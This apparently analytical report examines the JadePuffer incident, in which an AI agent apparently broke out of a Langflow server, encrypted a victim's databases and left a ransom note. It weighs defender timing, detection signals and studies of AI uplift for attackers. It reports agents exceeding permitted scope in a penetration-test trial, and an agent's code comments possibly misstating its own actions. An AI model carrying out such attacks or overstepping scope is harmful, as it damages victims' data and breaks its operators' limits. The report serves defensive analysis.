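| About 8 minutes | Tests for a way out of the database, before the encryption |
| About 30 minutes | The extortion phase, by Crystal Morin's estimate |
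| 5 minutes 27 seconds | In the July attack, from the first escape script to the one that started encryption |
| Weeks | Between sessions in which the attacker responded to planted text |

The 31 seconds are the time the agent took to make one correction. A team that spotted the agent's first test for a way out of the database would have had at least eight minutes before the encryption began. The agent also set the Langflow server to contact the attacker every half hour, which would be of little use in an attack meant to last seconds. The sessions were weeks apart, which suggests there was an even earlier chance to notice the intruder, although nobody would have been trying to keep it out if the server was Sysdig's decoy.

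Eliyahu's claim could be true for a company that first notices an attack when encryption starts, but such a company would also have little time to respond to a human attacker's ransomware. The time defenders have depends on where their alarms are as well as how fast the attacker works.

Renfrow's conditional version fits the evidence better. He told Muncaster that defenders would lose valuable time if an agent could do in minutes what takes an experienced operator several hours. That comparison is still an estimate, because Sysdig did not time a person carrying out the same attack.

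In *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), an article for the site Assured Intelligence, Cobalt executive Obadiaru advised companies to compare their average detection and response times with a compressed attack rather than one lasting the usual several hours. By Morin's estimate, a company that needed an hour to respond would have lost its databases, while one that needed ten minutes might have saved some of them.

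Barney cited a Keeper study in which 72% of organisations could not detect credential misuse in real time. Many noticed unauthorised privileged access only hours after it began. Keeper sells a remedy, but if its figure is roughly right, many organisations are already too slow to stop a competent human attacker. An agent's extra speed would matter most to those that now respond within an hour or so.

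Murata said in Information Security Buzz that JadePuffer makes "human-dependent incident response models completely obsolete", a stronger claim than one attack can justify. But some officials also expect defence to need more automation. Muncaster reports that on 7 July the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use agentic AI to protect critical systems. The agency warned that attackers would soon be able to run attacks autonomously from beginning to end. Muncaster links the plan to JadePuffer, but does not report that the agency did.

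### The case for fundamentals

Renfrow also urged companies not to focus solely on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", since the stolen credentials and lost data are the same either way. O'Connor, who wrote a SANS course on cybercrime investigations, said that "whether it's agentic or not is irrelevant" if a company's programme for finding and closing exposed systems is working (DeGrazia, 2026, *SANS Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026*). Barney told TechFinitive, in *When AI agents attack*, that the conclusion was "less dramatic than the predictions and more dangerous than the headlines suggest".

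The attack relied on old, published flaws and default passwords, which supports what practitioners said. *Autonome Ransomware*, a German-language article from the security vendor Trend Micro, says that default or unchanged credentials made two phases of the attack possible. Its count probably includes the Nacos signing key, although the key's owner had apparently changed it.

It is less clear which of these precautions would have saved the victim. Patching Langflow, which TechRadar wrote could have prevented the attack, might not have protected the victim. The Langflow server was probably Sysdig's decoy, left vulnerable on purpose. The victim's database was directly reachable from the internet, and the attacker already had its root password, so the attacker could have connected from another machine. Restricting which addresses could reach the database, or changing the stolen password in time,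 would have been more useful. Barney's diagnosis of a credential failure therefore fits the victim's case better than TechRadar's emphasis on the patch, though it also suits his employer.

The arguments about speed and fundamentals are compatible, because good maintenance keeps many attackers out and speed matters once one gets in. Vincent said patching remains important because AI can help attackers exploit known flaws faster. Although Murata spoke of obsolescence, she called basic security hygiene "an effective barrier".

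Varadarajan and Jim Sherlock of ProCircular argued that agents also change which systems are worth attacking. Sherlock said a forgotten server might not be worth a human attacker's time but could be worth attacking if an agent could do it "for pennies". That is plausible, though neither gave figures. Varadarajan overstated the change by saying such systems "once sat safely" at the bottom of the to-do list. CISA had already listed the Langflow flaw as actively exploited in May 2025, over a year before the JadePuffer report.

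Murata wants company boards to fund systems that isolate an intruder instantly, while Renfrow puts more weight on patching, limiting access and proving that recovery works. Automatic isolation can shut down a healthy production system after a false alarm. Trend Micro advises companies to require approval before their own AI systems take actions with serious consequences. That would be hard to combine with instant isolation if an AI agent were in charge of it. If a company still has an administrator account open to the internet, closing it is the better first step because it helps against both fast and slow attackers.

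Patching can also be too slow. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a summary of earlier work by Sysdig, describes a different Langflow flaw that became public on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's decoys recorded attempts to exploit it within 20 hours. Companies that install updates weekly would have been too late, so they also need measures that limit what an intruder can do.

### What the advice means in practice

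One defence is to keep credentials off servers that outsiders can reach. Langflow connects AI models to other services, and people who run it often store the keys to those services on the same machine. An intruder who takes over Langflow can collect them all. Clark recommended storing them in a separate secrets manager, a program that releases a credential only to software entitled to use it. Eliyahu advised security teams to ask what their AI-related systems hold and what the credentials on them can reach.

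Morin told Muncaster that AI infrastructure had become "one of the richest credential surfaces organisations own", and pointed to the keys and wallets on the Langflow server. If that server was a decoy, Sysdig chose what to put on it, so its contents are weak evidence of what companies usually keep on such machines. Keeping keys off these servers is still sensible advice, because it limits what an attacker can steal.

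Clark also recommends limiting outgoing connections. Many companies filter the traffic coming into a server but let the server contact almost any address. A list of permitted destinations could have stopped the Langflow machine from contacting the attacker or reaching somebody else's database. The owner of the Langflow machine would have had to set up the list, and it would not have protected the victim if the attacker had used a less restricted server.

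Backups matter more when paying the ransom may not recover the data. Morin called this "a business continuity problem", and Trend Micro recommends offline, unalterable backups of the systems that store configuration records and metadata. Renfrow adds that companies should regularly test whether they can restore their systems instead of assuming they can.

Trend Micro's main recommendation concerns detection. Security companies share lists of known malicious files and internet addresses, and their products block whatever matches. According to Trend Micro, JadePuffer left almost nothing to put on such a list, because the agent wrote code for this particular victim and ran it without installing a malicious program. Its behaviour is harder to change. Trend Micro suggests raising an alarm when:

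- an application server starts a process that decodes and runs hidden code
- a server contacts an outside address at fixed intervals
- a database encrypts many configuration records and then deletes the originals.

The July attack supports this advice. Common threat intelligence tools did not recognise the ENCFORGE program when Clark examined it. The attacker also sent the first escape script one line at a time so that no single request would look dangerous to a scanner. But Langflow never needs to create containers, so its attempt to do so would have been a clear warning.

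The same attack also shows that the older method still has some value. The attack came from an internet address that Sysdig had already published, so anyone who blocked that address on 1 July would have stopped this attempt, at least until the attacker switched to another. Trend Micro itself gives customers a search for the address.

### Whether defenders can rely on the agent's comments

On 1 July, Clark wrote that the comments in an agent's code make its intent "legible", which he called an opportunity for detection and triage (deciding which alarms matter most). TechRadar agreed that the comments would help detect similar attacks, and Security Buzz's *Inside the Extortion Operation With No One Behind the Keyboard* called them an "unexpected gift".

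In *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, Trent (2026), who writes a security newsletter, makes the fullest case for using explanatory code comments to detect attacks. He suggests searching scripts for dense explanations next to code that encrypts data, collects passwords or deletes files in bulk. He argues that the comments are "expensive for an adversary to systematically strip" if the agent is to keep working well.

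That is doubtful, because Python ignores comments when it runs a program. An attacker could have a small tool remove them from each payload before sending it, while the model kept the full version, or could tell the model not to write any. In July the attacker's scripts still had short comments labelling the steps, but ENCFORGE arrived as a compiled program, which normally contains none of its author's comments.

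A more basic problem in June was that the commented code ran on the Langflow server and the victim's database received only the resulting commands, so the victim could not read the agent's remarks about which databases to delete. Sysdig could read them because it was recording the Langflow server. Even there, the code arrived in encoded form, and a scanner would have had to decode it first.

Programmers who use AI assistants also produce heavily commented code, so detection based on comments alone would often raise false alarms. DeGrazia listed emojis and unusually uniform formatting as further signs of AI authorship. O'Connor compared the method to authorship analysis, in which investigators use writing style to link accounts on criminal forums. The method is better suited to studying captured code than to stopping an attack in progress.

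Trent acknowledges that hunting for comments does not replace behavioural detection or access controls. He also recommends looking for a failed action followed within seconds by a refined, successful one. This signal is more reliable because an attacker can easily remove comments but can hide the speed of its corrections only by slowing down.

Trend Micro advises investigators to treat an agent's comments about its own actions as unconfirmed. Its clearest example of a false comment is the agent's statement that it had backed up the data to another server, which Trend Micro thinks the model invented. But Sysdig said only that it had found no evidence of a transfer, and Clark later told CyberScoop that the human operator had provided a staging server for stolen data. An investigator who dismissed the comment as a hallucination could miss a real theft.

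## Whether AI agents lower the skill needed for cybercrime

How urgently defenders need to act depends partly on how many people can now mount such an attack. Clark said the skill floor had fallen to the price of running an agent, and some of the coverage went further. But writers conflated three claims: that an attacker needs less technical knowledge than before, that each attempt costs less, and that people without skills can earn money this way. The third doesn't follow from the first two, because an attack that is easy and cheap to launch could still bring in nothing.

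The law firm Mishcon de Reya touched on all three in its 14 July 2026 article, *JADEPUFFER: the emergence of Agentic AI in ransomware operations*. The table compares its wording with Sysdig's and TechRadar's.

| Claim | Clark, for Sysdig | TechRadar | Mishcon de Reya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need less knowledge | An operator needs no deep expertise in any one step | "Anyone" can create and run such an operation | Less experienced attackers could do what once took specialists |
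| Each attempt costs less | Close to nothing if the agent runs on a stolen account | Testing is "low-effort" and automated | Attackers could scale up, perhaps with several intrusions at once |
| Unskilled attackers can earn money | Not stated | Implied, as the direction in which the cybercrime-as-a-service market is heading | Implied, as a possible change in "the economics of cybercrime" |

Clark mixes the first two claims in the sentence about the skill floor by measuring skill in money. That measure works only if someone who can pay for an agent needs to know nothing else, which is a stronger claim than Clark's remark about deep expertise. Mishcon de Reya qualifies its prediction with "if this trend continues" and "could". But it uses the term agentic threat actors to mean AI systems, while Sysdig means the operators who use them, so Mishcon de Reya overlooks what the operator has to know.

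None of the three says outright that unskilled attackers will make money. ZeroFox came closest in August, when it predicted in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* that agentic tools would "expand the total pool of viable ransomware operators". The word "viable" suggests that these operators would get paid.

### How much the operator needed to know

If Sysdig is right about the agent, the model did work that would otherwise have required someone familiar with Langflow, MySQL and Nacos. But a person chose the victim, supplied the servers and probably obtained the database password, and nobody outside the operation knows how much skill that took. The operator might have broken into another system to get the password, or bought it. ZeroFox thinks the move to the database server shows that the attacker already knew something about the victim's systems.

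The password also mattered more than the agent's best-known feat, repairing a Nacos administrator account in 42 seconds. The encryption code that Clark published logs in to the database as root and does not use that account. Anyone who had the password and knew some SQL, the language of database commands, could have encrypted the records and left a ransom note. Clark also mentions high-volume ransom campaigns against MySQL that reuse the same contact addresses across thousands of victims, so criminals were already attacking databases in bulk before JadePuffer, presumably with simple scripts. The agent may have spared its operator from learning how two unfamiliar systems worked, but encrypting a database and demanding a ransom already required little expertise.

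Scholes quoted Aaron Walton of Expel, who took the missing decryption key as a sign that the operator was an amateur. If Walton is right, JadePuffer is good evidence that attackers need less knowledge, since an amateur was able to wreck a production server. But the agent wrote the code that failed to save the key, so the mistake shows only that the operator didn't check the code or tell the agent where to keep the key. An experienced criminal trying out a new tool might be just as careless.

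ENCFORGE, the program that followed in July, handles keys properly. ZeroFox reads this as the operator learning from the first attack, but says the operator may have had the program all along. In that case, the operator either was not a beginner in June or had got the program from someone more experienced.

### What the attack cost and what it could earn

Sysdig has published no estimate of what JadePuffer's agent cost to run, and the NYU prototype's $0.70 cost is a poor guide. Clark's near-zero figure is based on the assumption of LLMjacking, which Sysdig did not observe in this case.

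Other attackers have used stolen AI keys in attacks, though. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole AI keys during their intrusions. An attacker then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That attacker paid nothing for the AI, which is the situation Clark had in mind.

Clark expects agents to try to exploit old flaws at almost no cost, but he doesn't say how often they would succeed. A thousand attempts are worth something to an attacker only if a few reach a victim who pays.

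The June attack is poor support for the claim about earnings. Nobody has reported a payment, and a victim who learned that paying would restore nothing would have had little reason to pay. Nothing in the ransom note indicated this, but anyone who searched for its contact address after 1 July could have found Sysdig's report. An extortionist who has copied the data can still threaten to publish it without a key, but the note, as Clark printed it, contains no such threat.

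ZeroFox gives two other examples of AI-assisted ransomware with poor encryption. FunkSec, a group whose operators ZeroFox calls inexperienced, claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. Researchers at the security company Check Point believe the group used AI to help write its ransomware. The group demanded only about $10,000 on average and handled its keys so carelessly that the antivirus company Avast could release a free decryption tool. In the 2026 Sicarii ransomware, a bug reportedly introduced by AI made recovery impossible even with a working decryptor. FunkSec's attacks suggest that inexperienced people can attack many victims with some help from AI, but ZeroFox doesn't report how much money the group received.

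### What criminals were buying

ZeroFox also watches criminal forums and Telegram channels, where a lower skill threshold might show up as products for beginners. In the first half of 2026, ZeroFox saw the trade in misused chatbots and stolen AI accounts grow rapidly. Chatbots such as WormGPT 4 cost from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. They write phishing messages and malicious code on request but don't take an attack from one stage to the next.

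ZeroFox cites the security company Halcyon, which found that posts mentioning AI rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026 across the forums, markets and channels it tracked. These posts show interest in AI, and some may be advertisements or boasts.

As of early August, ZeroFox had found no packaged agent toolkit for sale. Its analysts concluded that criminals were still gathering the components, and that press coverage of agentic ransomware as an imminent mass-market threat went beyond the evidence. They believed the absence was real and not a gap in their monitoring, but warned that they were badly placed to see tools that groups build for their own use.

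The absence of a kit for sale is weak evidence that beginners face a barrier. In September, Anthropic pointed out that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI already give anyone much of the software needed to run an attack through agents. Criminals have little reason to buy a kit if they can get most of one for free. The method could therefore spread without an advertised kit, although ZeroFox treats the first one as a sign that it is about to spread.

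### Whether ZeroFox's forecast held

ZeroFox expected the next publicly attributed agentic ransomware campaign to come from an unknown or little-regarded group rather than one of the ten leading ones. Established groups such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit depend on victims believing that payment will bring a working decryptor, and ZeroFox thought agent-written code was still too unreliable to maintain that trust. Its analysts also expected inexperienced attackers to get caught more often. If the forecast came true, it would therefore partly reflect who gets caught, as well as who uses agents.

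Two later ransomware cases bear on this question. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes Sophos's investigation of the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. In late August, Sophos recovered records from Cursor, an AI coding assistant, that showed the attackers giving agents VPN logins, targets and objectives. The agents mapped the victims' networks, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little guidance. In some networks they gained control of the system that manages the organisation's accounts, and three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People still broke in and deployed the ransomware. Baciu considers the other case, the 3AM affiliate's attack on British schools, part human and part agent.

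Neither case clearly meets Sysdig's definition of agentic ransomware, because people seem to have stayed involved in the technical work, so strictly speaking they don't test ZeroFox's forecast. If the definition is applied more loosely, the forecast partly held up, since neither Aur0ra nor 3AM is among the established groups that ZeroFox named. But ZeroFox didn't list its top ten, and both attackers had a working ransomware operation behind them, unlike the inept newcomers it had in mind. The cases better fit another ZeroFox prediction, that organised groups would use agents for parts of an attack and keep people in charge of the rest.

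Aur0ra's instructions to its agents also suggest that the operators were skilled. In the prompts Markovic quotes, one operator told an agent to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and try "less noisy" methods. Another asked for the backup servers and virtualisation systems, which an attacker would want to disable before encrypting anything. A complete beginner would probably not know to ask for these things. Sophos nevertheless concluded that AI can reduce the technical ability an attack requires, which is consistent with skilled operators if the agents filled in details they did not know.

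Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* quotes researchers at Gambit Security, who found that most of the agents' commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, but others never did. This supports ZeroFox's low opinion of agents' code, although failures don't hinder an attacker much if the agent keeps trying and nobody notices.

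The security company UltraViolet Cyber called the Aur0ra campaign "financially significant". If so, attackers can make money from operations in which agents do much of the work, but the campaign is not evidence that beginners can do the same.

It is also early to judge, because ZeroFox expects new criminal methods to take 12 to 18 months to spread widely and only five months have passed since Sysdig's report. ZeroFox's closest comparison is double extortion, in which attackers both encrypt data and threaten to publish it. The Maze group pioneered this in late 2019, and at least 15 ransomware families had adopted it by the end of 2020.

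### Experiments with novices and professionals

Experiments can test the claim about knowledge more directly by giving AI to some people and not others. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks. In some attempts they had code written by mid-2025 models, and in others they had only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, also favored the code, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker ones gained most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the top performers.

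*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found less of an effect. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. Half of them, chosen at random, could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

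On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. But the effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions, so the models seem to have helped them start more than finish. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

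The participants in that trial had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same team later gave the challenges to an agent, Claude Code, with models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

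This is the best evidence that the skill threshold has fallen, and it fell quickly. No novices took part in the second test, so the claim in the paper's title is still an inference, but a reasonable one because the prompts required no expertise. The absence of anyone defending the targets is a more serious limitation. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with active defenders. Many neglected servers on the internet have no active defenders either, and the team thinks novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

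More complicated networks are harder to attack. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only a few servers could be reached directly from outside. The researchers also let the agent work alone.

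| Result | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 65.95 on average | 26.75 on average | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The agent alone outscored the average tester in both groups, but it never got a foothold on the internal machines. Testers using the same model got one in 13 of 20 cases. They intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next. About 31% of the interventions came after the initial break-in, when the tester was trying to get further. JadePuffer's agent also apparently needed the root password from outside to get from the first machine to its main target. However, a single run without a tester is weak evidence, and a stronger model might have got further.

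A tester without AI got the best score, so expertise still mattered a lot. The testers with AI also had trouble controlling it. Fifteen of the 20 attacked something outside the permitted scope, compared with two of those without AI. A criminal with the same problem might destroy data they had meant to hold to ransom.

AI may be changing some of the skill an attacker needs instead of eliminating it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which people who knew little about security challenges but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate security knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. These backgrounds were not randomly assigned, so other differences between participants may have contributed. RAND's second test suggests that the required AI expertise can also be modest, at least on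 undefended systems.

None of these experiments covered finding a victim worth extorting, negotiating with them or collecting the money. The results are evidence of how much an attacker needs to know and, to some extent, how much an attack costs, but not of how much attackers earn.

### Anthropic's reports on less skilled attackers

Anthropic has evidence about real attackers because it can see what they ask Claude to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

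The score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so it doesn't measure skill directly. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help during live operations, when earlier requests had mostly been about preparation. They conclude that attackers are moving into riskier work without having to become more skilled.

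Most of the accounts had not reached that stage. Attackers used Claude to develop malware in 560 cases but to move between machines inside a network in only 54. The sample excludes accounts whose activity Anthropic knew too little about to classify, so the proportions may not hold for malicious users in general.

Anthropic went further in September, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Below it, the company wrote that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling" between state-backed operations and individuals. That is partly a different claim, because AI can save labour by letting one skilled person do the work of a team without making knowledge unnecessary. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opens with the stronger claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers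 over lone criminals.

Anthropic's cases better support the claim that AI saves labour than the claim that it lowers the skill needed, since the two described here don't seem like beginners' projects. In the most extensive case, an espionage operator whose activity matches that of a known Russian state group used AI to automate work such as phishing and rebuilding malware that security products had detected. In another, summarised by CyberScoop, two Chinese undergraduates had teams of agents look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

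The cases of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates are more ambiguous. One ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for embedded passwords and keys, but left their server's address and several access tokens exposed. AI may have supplied skills this person lacked, although many capable criminals are careless too. Another claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies' bug bounty programs after breaking into and extorting them. Figures for income from AI-assisted crime are rare, but these come from someone who knew how to exploit a flaw in a software supplier and reach its customers.

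Anthropic also says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators who accept this can't infer from a skilful attack whether the attacker is an expert or a novice. Anthropic's staff can at least learn something about what a user already knows by reading the prompts.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Several official bodies reported an increase in attacks in the autumn, as one would expect if far more people could now carry them out. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, much as ZeroFox had expected. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and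 more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose roughly eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though this is not a finding about each case. A single break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so reports may have risen faster than attacks.

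On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The warning describes the targets but contains little about how skilled the attackers are.

A lower skill threshold would help explain these reports, but so would the same attackers working faster. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, professionals with AI found nearly three times as many weaknesses as those without it. If criminals gained as much, the number of attacks could rise steeply without any new attackers. Lower costs would have a similar effect if they made forgotten servers worth attacking, as Sherlock argued. The British agency's description fits the claim about lower costs better than the claim about the knowledge attackers need.

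Counting attackers instead of attacks would help separate these explanations, but this is hard when one person can run many agents under different names. Mistakes may be easier to count. ZeroFox expected inexperienced users of agents to leave behind broken encryption and invented payment details. If beginners account for much of the rise, investigators should be finding more cases where the attacker could not have restored the data or collected the ransom.
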